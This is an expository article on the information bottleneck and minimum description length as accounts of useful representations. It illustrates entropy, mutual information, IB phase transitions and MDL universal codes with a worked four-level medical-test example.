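# The information bottleneck and minimum description length as accounts of useful representations

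## What makes a representation useful, and how can bits measure it?

In machine learning, a representation is what an encoder produces from an input. For example, an encoder might turn a sound recording into a list of frequencies, or a photograph into the activations of one layer of a neural network, which are the numbers that the layer's units output. Later steps use the representation instead of the input. Two principles from information theory offer a way to judge what the encoder should keep.

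Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the information bottleneck (IB) in *The information bottleneck method* (1999). Under IB, a good representation keeps the information in the input that is relevant to a chosen target and discards the rest. These two aims compete, so an adjustable weight sets how much extra detail about the input is acceptable for a given gain in relevant information.

Minimum description length (MDL) is older than the information bottleneck. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978 (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*). Under MDL, the best model of a data set is the one that minimizes the combined length of two descriptions, one of the model and one of the data given the model. Extra detail in a model is therefore justified only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model.

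Both principles count bits, but IB counts bits about the input, while MDL counts bits for the model and the data.

### Keeping everything and keeping nothing

X is the input, T is the representation, and Y is the target that T should help predict. The encoder maps X to T. This mapping can be random, so its general form is p(t|x), the probability of each representation t given each input x.

Two encoders are always available, but neither is useful. One maps every input to the same symbol, so its output is as short as possible but carries no information about Y. The other copies the input, T = X, which loses nothing but makes Y no easier to predict from T than from X. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, object that such a copy passes the usual test for holding all the relevant information, even though the encoder has extracted none of it.

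The copying encoder is also a problem in practice. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a paper on how groups of neurons might represent probabilities, considers a "copycat" network that passes its inputs through. A reader of its output can do as well as a reader of a network that has computed the relevant quantity, so good performance is not enough to distinguish the two. The paper therefore adds a second test, which checks whether the neurons have discarded all other information.

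Which information a representation can discard depends on the task. Tishby and colleagues give the example of speech. A transcript has entropy orders of magnitude lower than the sound wave's, yet it keeps every word. It is a poor summary for identifying the speaker, though, because it leaves out the voice. The sound alone doesn't determine which information to keep. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded information theory as a theory of transmitting messages and deliberately left aside their value to the recipient. Tishby and colleagues used the second variable, Y, to define which information is relevant.

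### Four inputs and one yes-or-no target

We can calculate every quantity in a small example. Let X take the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability, and let Y be 0 or 1. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 for X = 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively. X could be a four-level reading on a medical test, and Y could be whether the patient has the illness.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits:

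H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For four equally likely inputs, this gives H(X) = 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify which one occurred. Y is 1 for exactly half of all patients, so H(Y) = 1 bit. Entropy is lower when the two values are not equally likely. If Y were 1 with probability 0.9, H(Y) would be 0.469 bits.

Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning another:

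I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains once X is known, averaged over the inputs. The remaining entropy is 0.469 bits for inputs 1 and 4 and 0.881 bits for inputs 2 and 3, which averages to 0.675 bits. Learning the input, which holds 2 bits, therefore removes I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.675 = 0.325 bits of uncertainty about the target. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

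Suppose the encoder outputs only whether the reading was low, {1,2}, or high, {3,4}. In the low group the chance that Y = 1 is 0.8, the average of 0.9 and 0.7, and in the high group it is 0.2. The entropy of Y within either group is 0.722 bits, so this coarse code keeps I(T;Y) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits about the target. It uses I(X;T) = 1 bit to describe the reading. The full code, which outputs the exact reading, uses 2 bits and keeps 0.325 bits about the target.

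| Code | Bits about the input, I(X;T) | Bits about the target, I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| One symbol for everything | 0 | 0 |
| {1,4} and {2,3} | 1 | 0 |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | 1 | 0.029 |
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 1 | 0.278 |
| All four inputs separate | 2 | 0.325 |

The three codes in the middle of the table are the same size but differ greatly in how useful they are for predicting Y. Grouping 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 leaves Y at even odds in both groups, so knowing the group doesn't help predict Y. Grouping neighbours keeps about 86% of the available information using half as many bits as the full code, and the second bit adds only another 0.047 bits of information about Y.

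In all of these codes the input determines the symbol, so I(X;T) equals H(T), the entropy of T. With a random encoder, the two differ. If T is a fair coin toss independent of the input, H(T) is 1 bit and I(X;T) is zero. Tishby and colleagues penalize I(X;T) because it excludes randomness unrelated to X.

### What an encoder can lose

An encoder sees only X. Whatever T has to do with Y must therefore come through X, and it follows that no encoder can add information about the target. This is the data processing inequality:

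I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof is short, and Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a course on information theory, gives it in a few lines. Take the information that X and T together hold about Y, and split it in two ways. Counting X first gives I(X;Y) and nothing more, because T is uninformative about Y once X is known. Counting T first gives I(T;Y) plus I(X;Y|T), which is whatever X would still add for someone who already has T. The two totals are equal, so

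I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = I(X;Y|T)

and the right-hand side cannot be negative. In the example, no processing of the test reading, however clever, can yield more than 0.325 bits about the illness.

The size of the loss has a useful second form, which needs one more definition. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a distribution q stands in for the true distribution p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]

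The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Forecasting Y = 1 with probability 0.8 when the true probability is 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.053 bits. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (Domb, 2026) shows that the information an encoder loses about Y is exactly the average divergence between p(y|x), the forecast from the input, and p(y|t), the forecast from the representation. The coarse code replaces 0.9 with 0.8 for input 1, a divergence of 0.053 bits, and 0.7 with 0.8 for input 2, a divergence of 0.041 bits. Inputs 3 and 4 mirror these, so the average is 0.047 bits. This equals the difference between the information about Y in the input, 0.325 bits, and in the code, 0.278 bits.

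When the loss is zero, T keeps all the information that X has about Y, and statisticians call it a sufficient statistic. The classic example is the number of heads in a series of tosses of a bent coin. This number is all one needs to learn about the coin's bias, because every order of tosses with the same number of heads is equally likely.

A full copy of the input, T = X, is always sufficient, which is why statisticians also ask for minimality, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) note in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. A minimal sufficient statistic can be computed from any other sufficient statistic, which makes it the coarsest summary that loses no information about Y. To find it, Domb puts two inputs in the same group exactly when they have the same p(y|x). If each test reading came on red or blue paper at random, the colour would make no difference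 to the forecast, and the minimal sufficient statistic would leave it out.

The recipe allows no compression in the example without the paper. The four forecasts, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, are all different, so only the full code is sufficient. Yet dropping half of the bits about the input would lose only 0.047 bits about Y. Real inputs such as photographs probably have the same problem, since two of them rarely warrant exactly the same forecast. IB avoids this by trading one quantity against the other. The encoder should minimize I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), where β is the weight on I(T;Y).

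Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, argues that relevance depends on the loss, the rule that scores a prediction, as well as on the data. Suppose only the accuracy of the best guess matters. With the full code, the best guess is 1 for inputs 1 and 2 and 0 for inputs 3 and 4, and it is right 80% of the time. The coarse code leads to the same guesses, so it is already sufficient and the second bit is unnecessary. Under log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, the probabilities matter too, so the code must distinguish all four inputs. Mutual information corresponds to log loss. A representation can therefore carry less information about the outcome than the full code and still classify just as accurately. This matters when a paper reports one of these measures and draws conclusions about the other.

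### Probabilities as code lengths

MDL needs a way to turn a model into a number of bits. The link is a fact about codes. In a prefix code no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends without separators. The words 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code. Kraft's inequality limits how short the words can be: if outcome z has a codeword of length L(z), then

Σ 2^(−L(z)) ≤ 1

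and for any whole-number lengths that satisfy this, some prefix code has them. The four words above use up the allowance exactly, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Two words of length 1 and a third of length 2 would come to 1.25, and no prefix code has those lengths.

The terms 2^(−L(z)) behave like probabilities, since they are positive and sum to at most one. So every code implies a probability distribution, and every distribution implies a code, in which an outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this correspondence the tutorial's most important observation. A single symbol can have a fractional length, such as 0.152 bits, because one can encode a long sequence as a whole, and rounding then adds at most one bit to the total.

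Entropy is the average length of a code that matches the true distribution, and the KL divergence is how much the average increases when the code matches some other distribution. For example, the code 0, 10, 110, 111 matches outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. For the four equally likely test readings, it uses an average of 2.25 bits, a quarter of a bit more than the two-bit code 00, 01, 10, 11.

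A code is also unlikely to compress data much by luck. Grünwald shows that a code fixed in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 20 bits on a sequence of fair coin tosses. But if a sequence of 10,000 binary digits has about four times as many 0s as 1s, a code designed for that ratio needs only about 7,200 bits. Compression on this scale is evidence of real regularity, provided that nobody chose the code after looking at the data. Otherwise, one could assign the codeword "1" to the whole sequence and appear to compress it to a single bit. MDL prevents this by also counting the bits needed to describe the model.

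The same accounting applies to any model that gives probabilities for the next symbol. Such a model can serve as a lossless compressor, and better predictions make smaller files. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, report that gzip, a common program that looks for repeated strings, compresses one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes. The leading entry on a public benchmark, which predicts the text with neural networks, compresses it to about 97 megabytes. Both figures include the size of the program.

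In the medical example, suppose that a sender has to transmit the outcomes of 1,000 patients to a receiver who already has their test readings. This takes 1,000 bits with no model, about 722 on average with the coarse code and its two probabilities, and about 675 with the full code and its four probabilities. These savings are the mutual informations from the table, multiplied by 1,000. The finer code therefore gains 47 bits per thousand patients under both IB and MDL, but the two penalize it differently. IB penalizes the second bit that the code keeps about each patient's input, while MDL penalizes the extra message length needed to tell the receiver four probabilities instead of two, which the sender does only once.

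## How does the information bottleneck decide what to keep?

Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, already had a rule for discarding detail. Someone chooses a distortion measure d(x,t), a number that says how bad it is to represent x by t. The theory then gives the smallest rate, I(X;T), that keeps the average distortion below a chosen limit.

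Tishby and colleagues objected to the first step because the distortion measure determines which features of the input survive, so an arbitrary measure selects features arbitrarily. In the medical example, a measure that penalizes confusing odd readings with even ones leads to the code {1,3} and {2,4}, which keeps only 0.029 bits about the illness. A measure based on the distance between readings leads to {1,2} and {3,4}, which keeps 0.278 bits. Rate-distortion theory provides no reason to prefer the second measure. The problem is worse for speech because nobody knows exactly which components of a sound the auditory system uses.

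Their solution was to name a second variable, Y, instead of a distortion measure, which leads to the objective from the previous section:

minimize I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The minimum is over all encoders p(t|x), including random ones. The weight β sets the trade-off, so that one bit about the target Y offsets β bits about the input X. At β = 0 the best encoder sends every input to one symbol, and as β grows, it keeps finer detail. One can also fix the number of bits to keep about Y and minimize I(X;T) under that constraint. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that Witsenhausen and Wyner had studied this constrained problem in 1975, for a different purpose.

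### Why a divergence appears

The encoder is the only thing that can vary. Once it is fixed, two other distributions follow from it, namely how often each symbol occurs and what each symbol forecasts about Y:

p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|t)

To find the best encoder, Tishby and colleagues differentiate the objective with respect to each p(t|x), under the constraint that the probabilities for each x sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

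log₂ [p(t|x)/p(t)] = β Σ_y p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|t)/p(y)] + c(x)

where c(x) collects everything that doesn't depend on t. The sum on the right is almost a KL divergence. Subtracting β Σ_y p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x)/p(y)] completes it, and since this term depends only on x, c(x) can absorb the change. What remains is −β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)), so

p(t|x) = p(t) 2^(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))) / Z(x,β)

where Z(x,β) makes the probabilities sum to one. The solution in rate-distortion theory has the same form, with d(x,t) in place of the divergence. The bottleneck has therefore produced its own distortion measure, which is how badly the symbol's forecast of Y stands in for the input's forecast.

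For instance, suppose two equally common symbols give the illness probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Reading 2, which gives it a probability of 0.7, has a divergence of 0.041 bits from the first symbol and 0.841 bits from the second. With β = 5, the difference of 0.8 bits gives odds of 2⁴, or 16 to 1, in favour of the first symbol. For reading 1, which gives a probability of 0.9, the odds are 256 to 1. The encoder's assignments are closer to certain for inputs further from the borderline.

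Tishby and colleagues correctly emphasize that they did not assume the divergence anywhere, but the identity from the previous section makes the result less surprising. By that identity, the information that T loses about Y equals the average divergence between the two forecasts. Minimizing I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) is therefore the same as minimizing I(X;T) plus β times the average divergence, because the two differ only by the constant β I(X;Y). Measuring relevance by mutual information thus already determines the distortion measure. The user still has to choose what matters, but does so by choosing Y instead of a distortion measure.

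The objective also describes a practical coding problem. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020) note in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* that the method began from an intuition about relevance and that its connection to coding appeared later. A sender sees a long series of inputs and transmits a limited number of bits per input, and a receiver uses them to forecast each Y under log loss. The solution of the bottleneck problem gives the smallest rate that achieves a given average loss. A code can use a fraction of a bit per patient because the sender encodes many patients together.

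### The iterative algorithm

The three equations depend on one another. The encoder depends on the symbols' forecasts, which in turn depend on the encoder. Tishby and colleagues turn this circle into an algorithm:

1. Fix β and a number of symbols, and start from some encoder p(t|x).
2. Compute how often each symbol occurs, p(t).
3. Compute each symbol's forecast, p(y|t), by averaging the forecasts of the inputs that use it.
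4. Compute the divergence between every input's forecast and every symbol's forecast, and use the formula above to get a new encoder.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the encoder stops changing.

The medical example can be run with two symbols, β = 4 and an encoder that starts with only a slight preference. It sends readings 1 and 2 to the first symbol with probability 0.6, and readings 3 and 4 with probability 0.4. The symbols' forecasts are then 0.56 and 0.44. After one round, the probabilities for readings 1 and 2 are 0.68 and 0.60, and after two rounds they are 0.77 and 0.65. They settle at 0.978 and 0.868, with readings 3 and 4 as mirror images, and the forecasts settle at 0.765 and 0.235. From the same start with β = 2, the preference shrinks in every round until each reading is equally likely to go to either symbol.

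Every step lowers the same quantity or leaves it unchanged, and that quantity cannot fall below zero, so the iterations converge, though not necessarily to the best encoder. The quantity is convex, or bowl-shaped, in each of the three distributions when the other two stay fixed, but not in all three together, so the result can depend on the starting point. Suppose the first symbol stands for readings 1 and 4 and the second for 2 and 3. Both symbols forecast 0.5, so every reading is equally far from both, and the next encoder assigns each reading to either symbol with equal probability. Further iterations don't change this encoder at any β.

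No efficient method can avoid this difficulty in every case, unless P = NP. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) proves that computing the optimal value is NP-hard, even for a fixed rational β above 1. The proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. It constructs a bottleneck problem in which X is a random link of an enlarged network and Y is one of that link's two ends, so that a better encoder exists exactly when the original network contains such a group. Close approximation is also hard if the permitted error shrinks slightly faster than one over the number of inputs. Whether rougher approximation is hard remains an open question. The result concerns the worst case, and small problems such as the medical example are easy to solve.

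### The information curve

The information curve shows the most bits about the target Y that an encoder can keep for each number of bits it keeps about the input X. Only points on or below the curve are achievable. The curve is concave, so each additional bit about X brings less information about Y than the one before.

The slope of the curve at the solution for a given β is 1/β. To see why, draw all the points where I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) has some fixed value. They form a straight line with slope 1/β, and lower values of the objective give higher lines. The best encoder lies on the highest line that still touches the curve. At β = 5, the encoder therefore adds detail until a further bit about the input would bring only a fifth of a bit about the target. Solving the equations for the medical example gives these points:

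| β | Symbols in use | Bits about the input, I(X;T) | Bits about the target, I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.329 | 0.121 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.641 | 0.213 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.790 | 0.246 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.981 | 0.276 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.46 | 0.305 |

The encoder for β = 3 assigns readings 1 to 4 to the first symbol with probabilities 0.886, 0.736, 0.264 and 0.114. It uses 0.329 bits per patient and keeps 0.121 bits about the illness. Applying the hard code {1,2} and {3,4} to a random 32.9% of patients, and sending nothing about the rest, would use the same number of bits but keep only 0.091. The soft encoder keeps more because it randomizes the borderline readings, 2 and 3, more than the extreme ones.

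The curve can never be steeper than 1, because T cannot hold more information about Y than it holds about X. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) points out that, as a result, no encoder does better than one that keeps nothing about X when β is 1 or less. The limit on the slope also means that Tishby and colleagues were wrong to describe the curves as leaving the origin with infinite slope. In the medical example, the slope at the origin is 0.4.

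Exact formulas for the whole curve exist only in a few cases. In one, X is a fair coin toss and Y is a copy of it that is wrong with probability p. The best encoder then flips X with a probability q that β determines. In another, X and Y are jointly Gaussian vectors, and the best encoder adds noise to a linear projection of X. If Y is a deterministic function of X, the curve is a straight line up to a corner.

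### Thresholds where new symbols appear

As β rises, the number of symbols in use increases in jumps. With hard codes, where each reading always gets the same symbol, the thresholds follow from the table in the previous section. The two-symbol code {1,2} and {3,4} scores 1 − 0.278β and the single symbol scores 0, so two symbols beat one when β exceeds 1/0.278, about 3.6. Going from two symbols to four keeps one more bit about the input and gains 0.047 bits about the target, which is worthwhile only when β exceeds 1/0.047, about 21.

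Soft codes become worthwhile at a lower β than hard codes. At β = 3, the hard two-cell code scores 0.166, which is worse than the 0 for sending nothing, while the soft encoder scores −0.034. A soft encoder can prefer one cell over the other by an arbitrarily small amount, so it can send arbitrarily little information.

Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, derived a formula for the point at which such a small preference starts to pay. It uses a matrix with the entries p(x,y)/√(p(x)p(y)). The matrix's second-largest singular value, σ₂, is the strongest correlation that any numerical feature of X can have with any numerical feature of Y. The one-symbol solution becomes unstable at

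β = 1/σ₂²

For a yes-or-no target, σ₂² is the variance of the forecasts across inputs divided by the variance of the target. The forecasts 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.1, and Y has a variance of 0.25, so σ₂² is 0.4 and the threshold is β = 2.5. This test covers only small changes to the encoder, and in other problems a large change might improve the objective at a lower β. That doesn't happen in the medical example, because no encoder obtains more than 0.4 bits about the illness per bit about the reading.

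The same formula explains why noisy targets need a larger β. Agmon (2023), in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation*, works through the coin-toss case with a 30% error rate, where the correlation between X and Y is 0.4 and the threshold is 1/0.4² = 6.25. Gaussian vectors have one threshold for each direction in the input, at 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the share of that direction's variance that remains once Y is known. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy plot a case with λ values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The encoder starts to encode the first direction at β = 1.1, the second at 2, the third at 3.3 and the last, which is only weakly related to the target, at 10.

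Later thresholds work in a similar way. Wu and Fischer apply the formula within each existing symbol to check whether the inputs that share it still differ enough in their forecasts. They tested this on images of four handwritten digits, after corrupting the labels of some digits more than others. As β rose, networks learned to recognize the digits in order, from those with the cleanest labels to those with the most corrupted.

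In the medical example, the second change comes at β of about 15.6, when the encoder goes from two symbols to four. Just before it, the two symbols correspond almost exactly to {1,2} and {3,4}, with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2. The two new symbols appear with zero probability and mirror-image forecasts of about 0.84 and 0.16, and become more common as β increases. They do not split off from the old ones. Agmon calls this a cluster-vanishing bifurcation, because a new symbol's probability falls to zero as β decreases back to the point of change, and reports that it is more common in practice than the merging of two symbols, which is the type of change that occurs at β = 2.5.

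These thresholds suggest a way to choose starting points for the algorithm. *Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (Friedman, Mosenzon and colleagues, 2001) describes deterministic annealing, which starts with a single symbol at a very small β and raises β in steps. At each step it replaces every symbol with two copies, changes the copies slightly at random, and runs the iterations. It keeps both copies if they move apart and treats the symbol as unsplit if they become identical again. The result is a tree that shows which distinctions appear first.

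Friedman and colleagues used a two-sided version, which groups words and topics at the same time, on articles from 20 online discussion groups. The tree of topics largely matched the one a person would draw. For example, it put the religious groups together. Most topics went to a single cluster, but some words were split, such as "Clinton", which was divided between two clusters about politics. They say that the procedure is heuristic and may miss the global optimum. This would happen in the medical example, where two nearly identical copies of the symbol for {1,2} move apart only at β = 16. Between β = 15.6 and 16, the procedure would therefore keep two symbols although four are better.

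### What happens as β grows

The encoder formula depends on x only through its forecast p(y|x), so two inputs with the same forecast get the same probabilities for every symbol, whatever the value of β. This connects the bottleneck to the minimal sufficient statistic, which groups inputs together exactly when they have the same forecast.

Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, proved that merging all inputs with the same forecast before solving the problem changes neither the information curve nor the optimal value at any β. Suppose again that each test reading comes on red or blue paper at random, so that the input holds 3 bits instead of 2. An encoder that also records the colour keeps one more bit about the input but predicts no better. Merging can make the computation much smaller, because its size then depends on the number of distinct forecasts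 rather than the number of inputs. The theorem does not cover inputs whose forecasts are close but not exactly equal.

β controls how sharply the encoder separates inputs with different forecasts. As β goes to infinity, the encoder assigns each input to the symbol with the closest forecast, and with enough symbols it approaches the minimal sufficient statistic. In the medical example, that statistic is the full code, which no finite β reaches. The divergences are all finite, so every reading keeps some small probability of getting each symbol, and some information about the illness is always lost. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the bottleneck as a relaxation of the minimal sufficient statistic that allows random encoders and some loss of information about the target.

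### What the method takes as given

The user must first supply the joint distribution of X and Y. Tishby and colleagues assume that it is known and do not address how to estimate it from a sample. For four test readings this is a minor problem, because a few thousand patients would give good estimates of the four probabilities. But hardly any two photographs in a collection are identical, so one cannot estimate p(y|x) by counting how often each label occurs with each photograph. A model has to estimate it instead, and the model's errors carry over to the encoder. Applications to neural networks usually minimize a variational approximation instead of the exact objective.

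The choice of Y is the second input. If Y were the colour of the paper, the same equations would keep the colour and discard the reading. Many data sets come with a target, such as the transcript of a recording, so choosing Y is often easier than inventing a distortion measure. The choice is still a judgement about what matters, and the equations provide no way to check it.

The third is β. The theory describes the best encoder for each value of β but does not specify which value to use. The original advice was to try a range, which takes a lot of computation when each value requires training a new network. A value that is too low can also prevent learning. Wu and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s after flipping 20% of the labels, and below a β of about 3.25 the networks did no better than guessing. If the two digits are perfectly distinguishable, the formula 1/σ₂²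 gives a threshold of 2.8 for this task. With much noisier labels, the networks learned nothing until β reached around 500.

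## How does minimum description length choose a model?

Minimum description length starts from a sample, whereas the information bottleneck starts from a known joint distribution. In the medical example, someone has the readings and outcomes of n patients and must decide how many probabilities to estimate from them. The two-cell model has one probability for each of the groups {1,2} and {3,4}, and the four-cell model has one for each reading. The four-cell model always fits the sample at least as well, because it can match the two-cell model by giving both readings in a group the same probability. Fit alone therefore never favours the two-cell model, however few patients there are.

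Rissanen's rule therefore also counts the description of the model. In symbols, it minimizes

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis H in bits and L(D|H) is the length of the data D given H. A hypothesis here is fully specified, such as the two-cell model with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The second term is then −log₂ P(D|H). The patients' readings cost the same under every hypothesis, so the comparison can leave them out. L(H) is harder to define, because a probability can have infinitely many digits and the sender has to stop somewhere.

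### Why a family of distributions is not yet a code

In this literature, a model is usually a family of distributions, such as all coin-flip distributions with unknown bias θ. Kraft's inequality links a code to a single distribution, so a family alone does not determine a code, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Encoding each dataset with whichever member of the family fits it best does not give a decodable code. If a single patient is ill, the best coin has θ = 1, which gives illness a probability of 1 and a code length of zero bits. If the patient is healthy, the best coin has θ = 0, and the code length is again zero. The receiver gets an empty message in both cases and cannot distinguish them. With ten patients, the probabilities of the 1,024 possible sequences, each calculated with the coin that fits it best, add up to 4.66, while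 Kraft's inequality allows a total of at most 1.

The length under the best-fitting member still works as a benchmark. A real code's regret is the number of bits it uses beyond that benchmark:

regret = L(D) − [−log₂ P(D|θ̂)]

Here θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that gives the data the highest probability. For a coin, it is the observed frequency. A code is universal for a family if its regret grows more slowly than n, so that the regret per observation shrinks towards zero. The regret is the extra code length due to the model's complexity, and the codes below differ in how this extra length arises.

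### Four universal codes

For example, if eight of ten patients from the group {1,2} are ill, encoding their outcomes takes 7.22 bits with the best coin, θ = 0.8, and 10 bits as a plain list.

A two-part code first sends a value of θ and then the data:

L(D) = min over θ of [L(θ) − log₂ P(D|θ)]

Grünwald considers a version with nine permitted values of θ, 0.1 to 0.9, and gives them equally long codewords. Naming one takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, which brings the total for θ and the ten outcomes to 10.39 bits, slightly more than the plain list. The complexity penalty is the length of the codeword for θ, plus any extra bits needed to encode the data when the best value is not one of the nine. With hundreds of patients, 3.17 bits would hardly matter.

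Two-part codes waste some codewords, because the sender could also have described the same outcomes with θ = 0.7 or θ = 0.9. A Bayesian mixture code avoids this by averaging the probabilities under all values of θ, with weights w(θ):

L(D) = −log₂ ∫ P(D|θ) w(θ) dθ

For a list of values, the integral becomes a sum. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, so the mixture code is never longer than the two-part code with the same weights. With uniform weights between 0 and 1, the ten outcomes take 8.95 bits. The part of the code length due to complexity depends on how much weight lies near θ̂, so concentrating the weight far from θ̂ makes the code longer.

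The normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code, which Shtarkov introduced in 1987, starts from the best-fit probabilities and divides them by their sum:

P(D) = P(D|θ̂(D)) / Σ P(D′|θ̂(D′))

The sum runs over every data set D′ of the same size. For ten patients it is 4.66, so NML uses log₂ 4.66 = 2.22 bits more than the best fit for every sequence, and the test case takes 9.44 bits. No code has a smaller worst-case regret, because any other code must give some sequence a lower probability than NML does, and its regret on that sequence exceeds 2.22 bits. The uniform mixture uses fewer bits than NML on the test case, but its regret would be 3.46 bits if all ten patients were ill.

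The logarithm of the sum is the family's parametric complexity. It is large when the family contains a good fit for each of many different data sets. For a family of M distributions, it approaches log₂ M as the sample grows and is smaller when the sample is too short to tell some of them apart. Grünwald therefore interprets it as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable distributions in the family.

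A prequential code predicts each outcome from the earlier ones:

L(D) = Σ −log₂ P(yᵢ | θ̂(y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as a protocol between a sender and a receiver who share the inputs, the starting model and the training algorithm. After decoding each label, the receiver makes the same update as the sender and can then decode the next one. The sender therefore never has to transmit the parameters θ, which makes the code convenient for neural networks, whose parameters are hard to encode directly.

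The complexity penalty comes from the poor predictions made while there is little data, and it can be infinite. After two healthy patients, the observed frequency of illness is 0, so encoding an ill third patient would take an infinitely long codeword. Laplace's rule avoids this by adding one imaginary ill patient and one imaginary healthy patient to the counts, and its code lengths equal those of the uniform mixture. Adding half a patient of each kind instead corresponds to a different set of weights, called Jeffreys' prior, and gives 9.26 bits. For a coin, the order of the outcomes doesn't affect these totals, but with other models and training algorithms it can.

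| Code | Bits for the ten outcomes | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best coin in hindsight (not a code) | 7.22 | 0 |
| Two-part, nine values of θ | 10.39 | 3.17 |
| Bayesian mixture, uniform weights | 8.95 | 1.73 |
| NML | 9.44 | 2.22 |
| Prequential, half a patient of each kind | 9.26 | 2.04 |

Grünwald calls the early practice of inventing a reasonable-looking two-part code "crude" MDL, and the version built on small worst-case regret "refined" MDL. Rissanen regarded NML as the ideal and other codes as substitutes for when NML is too hard to compute. Grünwald and Roos are more pragmatic and accept any code that is never much worse than NML. They note that some newer codes do much better than NML on certain data and only slightly worse on other data.

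### Why a parameter costs about ½ log₂ n bits

The cost follows from asking how precisely a two-part code should state θ. Suppose the sender rounds θ̂ to a grid with spacing w. Naming a grid point takes about log₂(1/w) bits. Rounding by an amount δ lengthens the description of each outcome by the KL divergence between the two coins, which for small δ is about δ²/(2θ(1−θ) ln 2) bits. The average of δ² is w²/12, so the total cost is

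log₂(1/w) + n w² / (24 θ(1−θ) ln 2)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best spacing, w = √(12θ(1−θ)/n), which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Naming a grid point therefore takes ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant. The loss from rounding is 0.72 bits for any n.

With θ = 0.8 and 1,000 patients, the best spacing is 0.044, which leaves about 23 values, so encoding one takes 4.5 bits. A separate codeword for every possible number of ill patients, from 0 to 1,000, would take 10 bits. Most of the extra precision would be useless, because the observed frequency typically differs from the true probability by about 0.013.

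The prequential code gives the same figure. After i outcomes, the error in the estimate adds about 1/(2i ln 2) bits to the code length of the next outcome. The sum of 1/i up to n is roughly ln n, so the total added is about ½ log₂ n bits.

For k parameters the cost is (k/2) log₂ n, and under suitable conditions all four codes agree on it up to a constant. For NML the constant is known:

(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √det I(θ) dθ

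I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the distribution changes as θ changes. For a coin, the formula gives ½ log₂ n + 0.33 bits. At n = 10 this is 1.99 bits, slightly below the exact value of 2.22.

Because of the integral, two families with the same number of parameters can differ in complexity. Grünwald's example comes from psychophysics, where Fechner's law, y = a ln(x + b), and Stevens' law, y = axᵇ, both relate the strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt (2000) generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law with added noise and fitted both laws to each. Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of the samples because it is the more flexible family. Its higher parametric complexity corrects for this.

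The approximation holds when k stays fixed while n grows. Foster and Stine showed that when k is close to n, each further parameter adds much less than ½ log₂ n.

### Two cells or four?

In the medical example, the four-cell model saves 0.0468 bits per label over the two-cell model, on average. It has two more parameters, which cost 2 × ½ log₂ n = log₂ n bits. It therefore gives the shorter description when

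0.0468 n > log₂ n

which holds from about 156 labels upwards. The table adds the cost of the parameters to the average cost of the outcomes.

| Labels | No model | Two cells | Four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.5 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| 156 | 156 | 119.9 | 119.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 731.9 | 695.1 |

With ten labels, even the two-cell model isn't worth describing. It starts to pay at 14.

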